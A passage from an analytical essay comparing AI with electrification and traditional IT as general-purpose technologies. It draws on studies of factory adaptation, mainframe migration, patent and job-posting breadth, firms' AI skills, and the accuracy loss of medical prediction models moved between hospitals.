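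This adaptation was expensive, but much of it was the same from one industry to the next. A bolt maker and a printer both had to rearrange their machines, and they could follow the same principle. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries in the 1920s. Using a contrast from the economist Arnold Harberger, they liken this growth to yeast, which raises everything at once, rather than mushrooms, which come up in scattered places. Henry Ford also helped other manufacturers by openly sharing the engineering details of his assembly line.

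The methods also spread between countries. After the First World War, British manufacturers electrified faster than American ones had, and by the end of the 1930s they had caught up. David and Wright attribute this to followers being able to avoid the pioneer's mistakes. Timing varied by industry, and printers, clothing makers and textile mills electrified first because they cared most about cleanliness and steady speed.

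Electricity was only one cause of the growth in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly wages in American industry, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Firms responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. They favoured high-school graduates, mainly for their ability to learn a succession of new routines rather than for particular skills taught at school. Britain had no comparable supply of graduates, and its manufacturing productivity grew by only 1.9 per cent a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6 per cent before the war. Factories therefore needed cheap power and general schooling from outside, both of which any industry could use. Zeng and colleagues give internet bandwidth much the same role in their account of traditional IT.

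### Doubts about the comparison with computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David answered that computers in the late 1980s had spread only about as far as factory motors had around 1900, so disappointment was premature. According to Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, it took about 13 years after Solow's remark for a consensus to form that IT had contributed greatly to American growth.

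Jack Triplett objected that computer prices fell so much faster than electricity prices that the history of electricity was a poor guide to computers. David replied with Daniel Sichel's estimate that the price of computer services, including software, fell by 7.9 per cent a year from 1987 to 1993. Electricity prices fell by 1.3 per cent a year in the 1890s, 6.8 per cent a year in the following decade and 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920. This gap is far smaller than the one Jovanovic and Rousseau report for computers themselves, partly because software has become bulkier as processors have become faster. David's more basic reply is that the speed of change depends on how hard it is to alter everything around the new technology, and cheaper computers do not make a company easier to reorganise.

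Sichel objected separately that computers were too small a part of the economy's capital to contribute much to growth. He estimated that hardware and software together added about 0.26 percentage points a year. David accepted that this might be true, but said it did not explain why total factor productivity had almost stopped growing.

The historians David and Wright also fear that the concept of a general-purpose technology "may be getting out of hand", since other scholars' lists have grown to include the waterwheel, railways, lasers and even the factory system. They doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions. They propose ranking the candidates, so that the assembly line and automatic handling of materials fall under electrification. They also insist on tying each case to its circumstances, and complain that some formal models leave little room for history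 because they assume perfect foresight. If they are right, electricity on its own accounts for less of the growth of the 1920s, but firms still had to rebuild their factories to benefit from it.

One finding about computing is harder to reconcile with the framework. According to Highfill and Samuels, the consensus of the early 2000s credited IT with over a quarter of American growth in the period, through the production of IT and investment in it, but found limited evidence of spillovers. In theory, co-invention in the industries that use a technology should raise productivity by more than the equipment alone would. David's partial answer is that national accounts leave out most of what firms spend on retraining and reorganisation, so they miss some of the assets that firms build and make productivity look worse while firms are building them. This could explain a slow start, but it explains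 less well why spillovers were still hard to find after the boom.

### Mainframes, workplaces and medical records

Bresnahan expected computers to take even longer to pay off than electric motors because office work varies so much. He told Stanford News in 1996 that aeroplane factories and bicycle factories have more in common than Wal-Mart and Stanford University do. He was talking about computer networks, but Zeng and colleagues have a very similar worry about AI.

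He was also studying one such change. In the late 1980s, large organisations ran their payrolls, accounts and reservations on mainframes, big central computers that staff used through simple terminals. New "client/server" systems split the work between personal computers, which were easy to use, and shared machines that kept the data. The trade press expected organisations to switch quickly.

In *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) followed 12,545 American establishments that used a mainframe in 1989, close to 60 per cent of the country's large-scale users, until the end of 1994. They tracked when each site first tried the new systems, switched to them, and removed its last mainframe.

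The sites with the most complex systems were the unhappiest with their mainframes, so they should have switched from them first if the benefits decided the timing, but last if the cost of co-invention did. Some people instead blamed IBM and its rivals for locking customers in, or computer departments for protecting their own expertise.

Bresnahan and Greenstein tested these theories with data from 1989, before the switch began. One of their measures was the share of a site's important programs that its own staff had written. Staff had written none of these programs at a third of the sites, and a large share of them at a minority. Bresnahan and Greenstein concluded that the cost of co-invention, rather than lock-in or obstruction, had slowed the switch. Complex or unusual applications raised this cost, and commercial software could not easily lower it.

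In-house programming is an imperfect measure, because a computer department strong enough to write its own software may also be strong enough to resist change. The sample covers only sites that already had a mainframe, so the results apply to the most demanding uses of computers. The comparisons allow for each site's size and industry, and they imply that one bank could find adaptation much harder than another of the same size. This complicates the contrast with AI, because the difficulty came from each organisation's own history at least as much as from its domain.

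Adapting to computers involved more than rewriting software. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1999), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, combined data on firms' use of IT with a survey of their managers. They found that firms with more IT also tended to have more skilled workers and a different way of organising work, and that firms combining all three produced more than the separate contributions would suggest. Both findings are evidence that the three are complementary. The new organisation gave ordinary workers broader jobs and more decisions to make, and relied more on self-managing teams. The published version, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), adds new products and services to the combination. Well-run companies may simply be good at all of these, so the results do not prove that a firm would have gained by buying computers and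 then reorganising.

David reports that early studies found suspiciously high returns to computers, which largely disappeared once researchers counted the accompanying training and reorganisation. He also puts the full cost of owning a personal computer at up to ten times its purchase price, because it requires maintenance, user training and troubleshooting.

Electronic medical records are the case closest to the claim about AI. A 2014 study by David Dranove and his co-authors, summarised by Agrawal and colleagues, measured how hospitals' costs changed after they adopted electronic records. Larger hospitals, and hospitals in cities with many health-IT workers, were more likely to cut their costs, though the savings took several years. Hospitals without many such workers nearby saw their costs rise substantially and had gained little even six years after adoption.

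The hospitals that struggled had the software but lacked nearby workers who specialised in health-care IT, a form of the domain expertise that Zeng and colleagues associate with AI. The study covers a single, demanding industry, so it cannot show how common this problem was.

### Internet tools in cities and in the countryside

Some traditional IT did spread easily. Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein studied 86,879 American business establishments in 2000 and compared those in large cities with those in small towns and rural areas. Co-invention, the work of adapting a technology to a firm's own needs, is easier in cities, while cheap communication is worth more to remote firms. Tools that need a lot of co-invention should therefore spread fastest in cities, and tools that mainly make communication cheaper should spread fastest in remote areas.

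The researchers sorted internet uses by how much expertise each use required and whether it connected an establishment to others or worked mainly inside it.

| Use of the internet | Examples | Where adoption was more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, between establishments | Email, web browsing | Less populated areas |
| Basic, within an establishment | Internal web pages | No consistent difference |
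| Advanced, between establishments | Online sales to firms or customers | No consistent difference |
| Advanced, within an establishment | Software that manages a company's resources or customer relations | Larger cities |

The table shows both forces. Advanced tools did better in cities than basic tools of the same kind, and tools for communicating with outsiders did better in the countryside than equally difficult internal tools. For online sales, the extra benefit to remote firms seems to have roughly offset the extra cost.

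"Minimal adaptation" is therefore a fair description of email and browsing, but a poor one of the company-wide software in the last row, which Zeng and colleagues also count as traditional IT. However, the study records whether firms adopted a tool, not whether they benefited from it, and it compares places more directly than industries. A rural sawmill and a rural clinic could probably use the same email program, but the result for cities does not show that resource-planning software was harder to move from sawmills to clinics than from one sawmill to another.

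Even communication tools led to further changes when firms used them for more than messages. Agrawal and colleagues cite research showing that companies that successfully added an online sales channel had to change their products because the internet brought them more varied customers. Inside large firms, internet connections increased collaboration between inventors at different sites, but mainly between those already working on similar subjects. The researchers suggested that firms reconsider where they place their research groups.

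### Changing procedures and rebuilding content

The amount of work needed to adopt these technologies varied widely. A firm could start using email and change almost nothing else, but one that bought resource-planning software had to choose settings and rearrange its procedures around them. Some companies that moved to client/server computing had to rewrite programs that only they used, so traditional IT could also require new content. But the programmers who rewrote a payroll system already knew the pay rules, or could ask someone who did.

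Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, call machine learning a fundamental change from the first wave of computerisation because the system learns its own rules from examples. If the system performs badly at a new site, its developers often cannot fix it by asking the staff for the local rule, because nobody may know it. The developers may instead need local examples with known outcomes, which a contractor cannot produce quickly.

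Suppose that one card payment in a thousand is fraudulent and that a bank needs a thousand examples of fraud to retrain its model. The bank then has to process a million payments, which takes 100 days at 10,000 payments a day but almost three years at 1,000 a day. Configuring an ordinary accounting program would not take the smaller bank ten times as long. The smaller bank could use examples from other banks, but only if their fraud looks similar, and it would not need to retrain a model that already works well on its own payments.

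The historical evidence therefore supports a narrower contrast than the one Zeng and colleagues draw. Electricity and large computer systems needed reorganisation, new skills and years of adjustment, much as AI does. Learned systems may also need their content rebuilt from local data, whereas email needed no such rebuilding and payroll software only needed someone to type in the rules.

General language models come with most of their content already in place, so in this respect they look more like traditional IT. The history of the personal computer suggests that a more general tool can still leave its users with plenty of work. In the 1970s, offices could buy dedicated word processors, machines designed for documents such as contracts, purchase orders and insurance forms. In the mid-1980s they switched to personal computers, which seemed more flexible and easier to upgrade.

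David argues that general-purpose machines and software left users to fit them to particular tasks. Staff took on new work, such as desktop publishing, and needed constant technical support, but groups worked together in much the same way as before. He does not call the choice of general-purpose machines a mistake, because nobody has measured what offices would have gained from specialised ones.

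## What patents and job postings show about AI's breadth and the skills it needs

Patents and job advertisements show that inventors and employers in most industries now work with AI. On these measures machine learning is roughly as widespread as cloud computing or telecommunications, so breadth alone does not set AI apart from traditional IT. The skills employers look for distinguish it more clearly. American companies have increasingly wanted AI skills from people who know the business, such as financial analysts and marketing managers, as well as from computer specialists. Investors valued AI slightly more at companies where business staff had these skills, and researchers found no similar pattern for databases or networks.

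### How patents measure breadth

A patent has to cite the earlier inventions it builds on. If patents in many fields cite an invention, it has probably proved useful in many fields. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, measure this with a generality index:

*G* = 1 − (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …)

Here *s*₁ is the share of an invention's citations that come from one field, *s*₂ the share from another, and so on. Suppose ten later patents cite an invention: four in computing, three in medicine, two in vehicles and one in farming. The squared shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30, so the index is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. If nine of the ten were in computing and one in medicine, the index would be 0.18, and if all ten were in one field it would be zero. The index is the chance that two citations picked at random, with the first put back before the second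 pick, come from different fields.

The index works badly for inventions with few citations. An invention with two citations cannot score above 0.5, even if they come from different fields. Hall and Trajtenberg correct for this by multiplying the index by *N*/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of citations. This raises the first example from 0.70 to 0.78 and the invention with two citations from 0.5 to 1, though a score based on two citations is hardly reliable. Almost half of all patents receive one citation or none, so the corrected index cannot be calculated for them.

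Recent patents also look narrower than they will turn out to be, because citations take years to accumulate. In Hall and Trajtenberg's data, average generality falls steeply from the mid-1990s only because the records end a few years later.

The score also depends on how the patent office divides technology into classes. The American system puts inorganic compounds in a single class but splits optics among several, so an optical invention can score as general even if only optics patents cite it. Finer divisions raise the highest possible score, from 0.75 with four fields to 0.99 with a hundred. The index treats all fields as equally far apart, so a camera patent cited in patents for microscopes and telescopes scores the same as one cited in patents for microscopes and cattle feed.

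Hall and Trajtenberg applied several such measures to the 780 most cited of nearly three million American patents granted between 1967 and 1999. Most of the top scorers were in traditional information and communications technology, and the most important were those behind internet transactions and object-oriented software, which builds programs from reusable parts.

Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022) applied the index to AI in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*. They first compared four ways of identifying AI patents among American patents granted from 1990 to 2019.

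| How to identify an AI patent | Patents found | Generality index, broadest fields | Broad fields citing the average patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords in the text | 67,187 | 0.76 | 2.15 |
| Citations to AI research papers | 178,004 | 0.73 | 1.83 |
| Patent codes and keywords chosen by the World Intellectual Property Organization | 158,652 | 0.72 | 1.82 |
| The US patent office's machine-learning classifier | 595,047 | 0.68 | 1.68 |

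Fewer than 11,000 patents count as AI under all four methods. In 2019, AI made up 3 to 17 per cent of new American patents, depending on the method. But all four groups of patents grew by an average of 13 to 16 per cent a year, and patents in many fields cited them.

The comparison with other technologies is mixed. The index is higher for all American patents than for any of the AI groups, yet more fields cite the average AI patent than the average patent overall. This is possible because Hötte and colleagues calculate the index for each group as a whole. If one patent's citations all come from farm machinery and another's all come from surgical tools, each scores zero, but the pair scores 0.5. A collection of narrow inventions can therefore look general, so the count for the average patent is the fairer test. AI does well on it, but so do genetic engineering and technologies for dealing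 with climate change.

### What employers ask for

Patents record inventions, so they don't show when a bank buys and uses a fraud detection model. *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022) uses job postings instead. A company that plans to use a new technology usually needs people who know it, and it advertises for them well before it could obtain a patent.

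Goldfarb and colleagues used 202 million American job postings from January 2010 to October 2019. The labour-market company Burning Glass had collected these from more than 40,000 online job boards and recorded the industry and skills for each one. The researchers started with every technology listed since 1995 on the consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle", a chart of emerging technologies, and kept the 21 that also appeared as skills in the postings. They excluded mobile phones and tablets, which were too broad to match to a skill.

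They turned the three marks of a general-purpose technology into four measures:

- For widespread use, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists normally use for income inequality. It is 0 if a technology's postings are equally common in every industry, and close to 1 if a single industry has nearly all of them.
- For continuing improvement, they counted the technology's research postings and also worked out what share of all its postings these were.
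- For invention in the industries that use the technology, they calculated the Gini coefficient again for research postings only.

A posting counted as a research posting if it listed a skill in research methodology or in laboratory, medical or clinical research. The table gives the 2019 results for some of the technologies.

| Technology | Gini, all postings | Research postings | Research share of postings | Gini, research postings |
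|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0.65 | 19,772 | 13.0% | 0.60 |
| Data science | 0.56 | 26,527 | 14.1% | 0.55 |
| Cloud computing | 0.62 | 11,274 | 1.9% | 0.63 |
| Robotics | 0.57 | 6,405 | 6.1% | 0.64 |
| Telecommunications | 0.55 | 6,354 | 1.6% | 0.74 |
| 3D printing | 0.75 | 1,569 | 12.5% | 0.82 |
| CRISPR gene editing | 0.95 | 2,609 | 71.1% | 0.90 |

Of the technologies in the table, only machine learning and data science did well on every measure, although telecommunications, robotics and cloud computing were more widespread than machine learning. CRISPR, for example, had a far higher share of research postings but was hardly used outside a few industries. The same method would have missed machine learning in 2010, when it appeared in 7,255 postings and had a Gini coefficient of 0.78.

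Goldfarb and colleagues assess machine learning together with five other data technologies because employers rarely asked for it on its own. In 2019, 36 per cent of data-science postings also mentioned machine learning, as did 54 per cent of postings for natural language processing (software that handles human language). Data mining, big data and business intelligence overlapped with these fields in the same way. People often group robotics with AI, but only 9 per cent of robotics postings mentioned machine learning. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that the cluster of six data technologies is relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology.

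The postings cannot show whether the six are different names for similar tools, newer tools replacing older ones, or tools that work best together. This matters for the comparison with traditional IT because the cluster includes business intelligence, which is largely traditional software for storing and reporting a company's figures. Business intelligence was also the most evenly spread of the six, with a Gini coefficient of 0.42.

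Goldfarb and colleagues checked their four measures against patents. All four helped predict how many patents a technology would have five years later, even after allowing for how many it already had. Only the Gini coefficient for research postings helped predict how many classes those patents would fall into, which is the more direct test of breadth.

The method ranks technologies but sets no threshold for calling one general-purpose. The closest thing to a benchmark is telecommunications, which other studies had already classified as general-purpose and which scored lower than the machine-learning cluster. But telecommunications was more mature by then and may have needed less research. Not every job posting leads to a hire, and some employers may list a fashionable skill to look modern. Scientists who use machine learning also do not necessarily improve it.

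The clearest difference between AI and traditional IT in these results is the research share. Machine learning and cloud computing were almost equally widespread, but research made up 13 per cent of machine learning postings and about 2 per cent of cloud computing postings. That fits the idea that firms have to invent more themselves to use a learned system. However, three of the four groups of research skills concern laboratories or medicine, so part of the gap may come from drug companies and hospitals hiring scientists who happened to know machine learning.

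Job postings also underrepresent technologies that people can use without training. Few employers ask applicants for skill in email, for example, because nearly everyone can already use it. A technology that needs a specialist at every site would appear in postings everywhere. Breadth in job postings therefore partly measures how widely a technology needs adapting, and machine learning's high rank is compatible with strong domain dependence.

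### Breadth of general language models

The postings end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. To study general language models, researchers have mostly estimated which work tasks a model could help with, using O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists what each occupation involves.

Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors published a widely used measure of this kind in *Science* in 2024. According to *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), six annotators judged the share of each occupation's tasks for which access to a language model would at least halve the time needed. If eight of an occupation's twenty tasks qualified, its exposure would be 40 per cent. By this measure, scientists, researchers and technologists were the most exposed groups. Baily and colleagues cite a warning that such measures are highly sensitive to their assumptions. Exposure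 is also a forecast about tasks, so a task can count as exposed even in a firm that has never connected a model to the records the model would need.

Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft analysed about 200,000 American conversations with the chatbot Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. They used a language model to match each conversation to O*NET's 332 general work activities, such as responding to customers' inquiries, and counted an activity only if it made up at least 0.05 per cent of use. They estimated how often the chatbot completed the user's task and how often it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. For each occupation, they multiplied the two rates for each activity, weighted the result by the activity's importance to the job, and added up the weighted results.

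Suppose half of a job consists of an activity that people bring to the chatbot, and the other half consists of activities that hardly appear in its conversations. The chatbot completes the task 80 per cent of the time, and in half of the conversations it can handle at least a moderate part of the activity. The job's score is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20.

Most occupations had some overlap with what the chatbot did well, which was mainly finding, explaining and writing information. Media and communication workers scored 0.38, construction trades 0.07, and home health aides and nursing assistants 0.04. Across occupations, the scores correlated at 0.73 with Eloundou and co-authors' forecasts, so the forecasts were broadly right about where models would be used. The correlation with wages was 0.13, weaker than earlier studies had suggested. Use also became more varied during the nine months.

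These scores measure overlap between activities, not use at work. Tomlinson and colleagues did not know users' occupations, and many conversations with a free chatbot have nothing to do with a job. Baggage porters, bellhops and concierges score 0.30, slightly above computer occupations at 0.29, presumably because their jobs also involve answering questions. Language models have probably done less for hotel porters than for programmers, despite the similar scores. The conversations also date from 2024, and the models have improved greatly since.

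Actual adoption is wide but shallow. Baily and colleagues bring together several American surveys:

- About 17 per cent of firms used some form of AI in March 2026, according to the Census Bureau.
- The consultancy McKinsey had put the figure at 88 per cent in November 2025, but its sample contained many more large corporations.
- Half of workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, according to Gallup, but only 13 per cent used it daily.

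AI use is also concentrated in certain occupations. Baily and colleagues cite a study by the AI company Anthropic that matched millions of conversations with its model Claude to occupational tasks. Occupations that make up 87.6 per cent of American employment accounted for no more than roughly their proportional share of the prompts, while programmers and scientists used Claude far more than their share of employment would suggest. Demand for AI skills is similarly concentrated. In May 2026, 31 per cent of job postings in the information sector mentioned AI skills, against an average of 7 per cent across all sectors.

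Baily and colleagues find stronger evidence for the other two marks of a general-purpose technology, which are that it leads to new products and keeps improving. New products built on AI models include agents that handle medical paperwork and tools that connect the models to robots. The improvement has come from both better methods and better chips. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months up to 2024, and one generation of Nvidia's processors ran language models roughly four times as fast as the last for about the same power.

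The same four economists' 2025 working paper, *Generative AI at the crossroads*, asks whether generative AI resembles a light bulb (an ordinary innovation), a dynamo (a general-purpose technology) or a microscope (a tool that makes research more productive). They think it has the characteristics of both the dynamo and the microscope. Their evidence on research is thinner. Their 2026 article found that, from 2023 onwards, about 60 public companies a quarter mentioned AI near words such as "research" on calls with investors. American AI patents rose by half, but the increase was complete by 2019, so ChatGPT cannot explain it.

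### Why many uses need not mean equal value

None of these measures shows how much a technology is worth to each user. Suppose two technologies are each used in ten industries of equal size. The first raises output by 2 per cent in every industry, while the second raises it by 20 per cent in one industry and has no effect in the other nine. Both add 2 per cent to total output, and both could generate the same number of patents, postings and conversations. The claim about AI would predict the second pattern for a technology that depends heavily on its domain, and that pattern resembles the very deep and very narrow commercial use of AI that Bresnahan described.

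The measures also don't show whether a trained system transfers or only the technique does. Job postings for machine-learning skills would show wide use whether a hundred hospitals each trained their own model to read scans or each hired one person to maintain the same purchased model.

### Where companies put AI skills

Tambe (2025), in *Workforce Reskilling for AI*, asks whether companies get more from AI when experts in the business itself have the technical skills than when only computer specialists do.

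A company that keeps its technical skills in one department can train those people well and use common standards, but everyone else has to go back and forth with them. Tambe argues that this back-and-forth is a bigger problem for AI than for a database, because AI produces decisions or recommendations that someone has to judge. A radiologist who doesn't understand how a diagnostic model works may trust it too much or ignore it when it is right. He compares the spread of AI skills to that of typing, which moved from typist pools into everyone's job because the people who knew what a document should say needed to edit it themselves.

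He defines algorithmic skills as the ability to use tools that generate decisions or content by themselves, including machine learning and data-science software but not databases or web technologies. Domain expertise means knowledge of a field such as medicine, law, accounting or sales.

His first source was American job listings from 2013 to 2016, about 61 million for the main period, from the company now called Lightcast, which also supplied Goldfarb and colleagues. Demand for algorithmic skills outside technical jobs rose throughout, and by 2016 only a third of the listings that asked for them were for IT occupations. Listings that asked for algorithmic skills were also more likely to ask for domain expertise, even among jobs with the same title, while listings that asked for data-management skills were less likely to. The combination of algorithmic skills and domain expertise was most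 common in jobs that involved making decisions or presenting results.

But skills in Microsoft Excel and resource-planning software, both traditional IT, also went together with domain expertise, as algorithmic skills did. In this respect AI resembled spreadsheets more than databases, which suggests that the important difference is between tools that the business uses directly and tools that specialists run for it. AI mostly falls in the first group, along with a good deal of older software.

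Because employers don't always get the skills they advertise for, Tambe also used data from online professional profiles, assembled by the company Revelio Labs. The data covered the skills that workers at large public companies reported from 2008 to 2021. AI and data-science skills spread steadily into non-technical occupations. Network and cloud skills became more concentrated among specialists, and the distribution of mobile-technology skills hardly changed.

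### What investors paid for

Tambe then tested whether companies gained from spreading the skills, using 7,198 annual observations of public companies from 2015 to 2021. The companies averaged more than $57 billion in market value and almost 30,000 employees. He measured AI investment by the algorithmic skills of each company's IT staff, since much of the software is free and much of the hardware is rented. Tania Babina and co-authors also infer AI investment from a company's workforce. Tambe measured how far the skills had spread by the share of workers who had them in occupations that need both domain expertise and decision-making.

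Tambe's regression compares companies in the same industry and year, and controls for their assets, equipment, employees and overall IT skills. Companies with more AI investment had higher market values, and the relationship was stronger where domain experts had more of the skills. Twice as much AI investment went with a market value about 3.4 per cent higher in the average company, and about 3.7 per cent higher in a company where the skills had spread one standard deviation more widely than average. Tambe describes the value of AI investment as 15 per cent higher in such a company, but his coefficients imply about 10 per cent. Either way, the difference in the company's total value is small.

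From 2015 to 2017, the pattern held for data science but was reversed for AI. From 2018 to 2021, it held for AI and weakened for data science. It was also stronger in larger companies, where going back and forth between departments is presumably harder.

Tambe repeated the analysis with other technologies. Database and network investment did not bring higher valuations where domain experts had AI skills, and AI investment did not bring higher valuations where domain experts had cloud or network skills. The pattern was weaker when he used occupations that involve little decision-making. These tests make it less likely that the main result only reflects companies being rich or technically advanced, since such companies would probably have done well on the other technologies too.

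Tambe's study is one of the few direct comparisons between AI and other IT, because it examines both in the same companies and years, using the same method. Most research on computers uses data from the 1980s and 1990s, while most research on AI uses later data and different measures, so it's hard to tell whether differences in their findings come from the technologies or from the data and methods.

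The technologies were at different stages, though. Databases and networks were decades old by 2020, and companies had already learned how to organise around them. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt found in the 1990s that firms with skilled workers and decentralised decisions benefited most from computers, which is quite close to what Tambe finds for AI. The move from data science to AI within his data also suggests that the pattern may apply to whatever technology is new. A fairer comparison would be between AI in 2020 and databases when companies were first adopting them, but no such data exist for the earlier period. The tests with other technologies also cover only the last two years, when the pattern for AI was strongest.

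### No-code tools and language models

Tambe expected AI skills to spread faster as the tools became easier to use. He separated "no-code" tools, which people can use without programming, from the rest, and found that skills in them were especially common among domain experts who make decisions. But the two kinds of tool may serve different purposes. If no-code tools mainly draw charts, for example, their popularity with managers is weak evidence of whether managers would build predictive models if that were easy.

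Tambe expects language models to speed up the change because they let people analyse data by asking questions in ordinary English. That is plausible, but his workforce data end in 2021, too early to show it. If he is right, technical skill will become less scarce and knowledge of the field will matter relatively more, because someone still has to know what to ask and whether the answer makes sense. But a model trained on a field's texts may also supply some of that knowledge. Tambe mentions translation as a case where algorithms may replace domain expertise, and interpreters and translators are among the highest-scoring occupations in Tomlinson and colleagues' data.

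### What Tambe's study cannot establish

The main result disappears when Tambe compares each company with itself over time instead of with other companies. If spreading AI skills raised a company's value, its value should tend to rise as the skills spread. Tambe suggests that companies change too slowly for seven years of data to show this. Another possible explanation is that valuable companies could hire people with AI skills when they were scarce. The most valuable companies did have the widest spread of skills early on, and the others later caught up. In the comparison over time, ordinary IT skills went with higher market value, which fits poorly with the idea that the returns came from AI.

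A high share price is also a forecast of profits, not evidence that the company has become more productive. The measure of skills is rough because it depends on what people choose to put on their profiles, and it cannot distinguish people who build models from people who can interpret their output. Tambe called the skill "expertise" in an earlier version of the paper, but the published title is *Reskilling the Workforce for AI: Domain Expertise and Algorithmic Literacy*.

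Even if the result is causal, it doesn't quite test the argument by Zeng and colleagues that the return to AI depends on how far a whole field has combined with it, which no single company controls. Tambe's regression removes differences between industries, so it compares banks with other banks, not with hospitals, and would miss any advantage that all banks share. The sample is also poorly suited to comparing those industries, since in 2018 it included 268 finance and insurance companies but only 24 in health care. Tambe finds a complement inside the firm, much like the training and reorganisation that earlier computers needed.

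## What happens when a trained predictive model is moved

A predictive model often becomes less accurate when another organisation starts to use it, even one that does the same kind of work. Pneumonia and sepsis models have performed worse when moved to other American hospitals, although one sepsis model worked very well after its move. Medical models first trained on broad collections of patient records usually lose less accuracy, and a modest amount of local data often recovers most of the loss.

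Unlike patent and job-posting data, these tests measure the trained system itself. They compare one hospital with another, so they show how much a model depends on its site within a single domain. They don't show how much performance a credit model would lose if it moved between banks, or a fault detector if it moved between factories.

### What can change at a new site

A predictive model estimates P(*y* | *x*), the probability of an outcome *y* given the inputs *x*, from one population's examples. Distribution shift at a new site can take three forms:

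- **Covariate shift:** The mix of inputs changes, but the same inputs still carry the same risk. A bank might train a fraud model mostly on small payments and sell it to a bank whose customers make large ones. The model had few large payments to learn from, so its estimates for them are close to guesses.
- **Label shift:** The outcome becomes more or less common, but the cases themselves look the same. For example, sepsis might be twice as common at a second hospital, with the same symptoms.
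- **Concept shift:** The same inputs come to mean something different. If doctors at one hospital order a certain blood test only when they suspect sepsis, the order is itself a warning sign. At a hospital that gives everyone the test, the order means nothing.

Label shift is the easiest to correct. Suppose a model was trained at a hospital where 20 per cent of patients have a disease, and it gives one patient a 50 per cent risk, or odds of 1 to 1. The overall odds of disease are 20 to 80, or 0.25, at the hospital and 2 to 98, or about 0.0204, at a clinic where 2 per cent of patients have it. Multiplying the patient's odds by 0.0204/0.25 gives about 0.08, which is a risk of about 7.5 per cent at the clinic. The clinic only has to know how common the disease is among its patients, whereas correcting a concept shift takes new examples with known outcomes.

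Without a correction, label shift can make alarms nearly useless. Suppose a test detects 80 per cent of the people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90 per cent of those who don't (its specificity). The table gives the results for 1,000 patients.

| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 160 | 16 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
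| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 14% |

The test is equally good at both places, but at the second one staff would learn to ignore it.

Most studies of moved models report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC doesn't depend on how common the disease is, so a model moved to a place where the disease is rarer can keep the same AUC even if most of its alarms become false.

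### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and an Indiana hospital network. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested each on images not used to train it. They used the Indiana images only for testing.

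| Training images | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models did clearly worse at each other's hospitals. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but the estimates there are rough because only 39 images showed pneumonia.

When Zech and colleagues tested the joint model on a mix of NIH and Mount Sinai images, its AUC rose to 0.931, although the model did no better than the single-hospital models within either hospital. The AUC rose because pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai images but only 1.2 per cent of NIH images. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861. Another network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9 per cent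 of the time, so a pneumonia model could easily have learned to do the same.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on the mixed images. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, scores rose on the mixed images but not in Indiana.

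The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore overstates what the joint model lost by moving, because much of the 0.931 did not reflect skill at reading X-rays. The joint model's score in Indiana was the highest of the three, though the small number of cases makes that uncertain. Part of the variation between hospitals may also come from the labels, since curators labelled the Indiana images by hand, while two different programs labelled the others from radiologists' reports.

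Other moves have reduced performance by anything from very little to a lot. In *Dual-domain adversarial learning and feature constraint for unsupervised anomaly detection* (2026), a detector of abnormal chest X-rays reached an AUC of 0.813 on a collection it had not trained on, compared with 0.831 for a version trained on that collection. In *Impact of data on generalization of AI for surgical intelligence applications* (2020), two models that analyse surgical videos were 83 and 90 per cent accurate at the centres that supplied their training videos, but 74 and 79 per cent accurate at a new one. The models were trained on only 95 videos.

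### Identical tests, different models

Distribution shift alone would make every copy of a model fail in the same way, but different models that perform equally well on the training population can behave quite differently on another. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training population.

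Suppose every diseased retina in one clinic's photographs has a visible lesion, and those photographs are also slightly dark because the clinic sees its sickest patients in a dim room. A model can learn to look for the lesion, the darkness or both, and it will score the same on that clinic's photographs whichever it learns. In a brighter clinic, only a model that relies on the lesion will still work. The random numbers used to start training may determine which kind of model the developers get.

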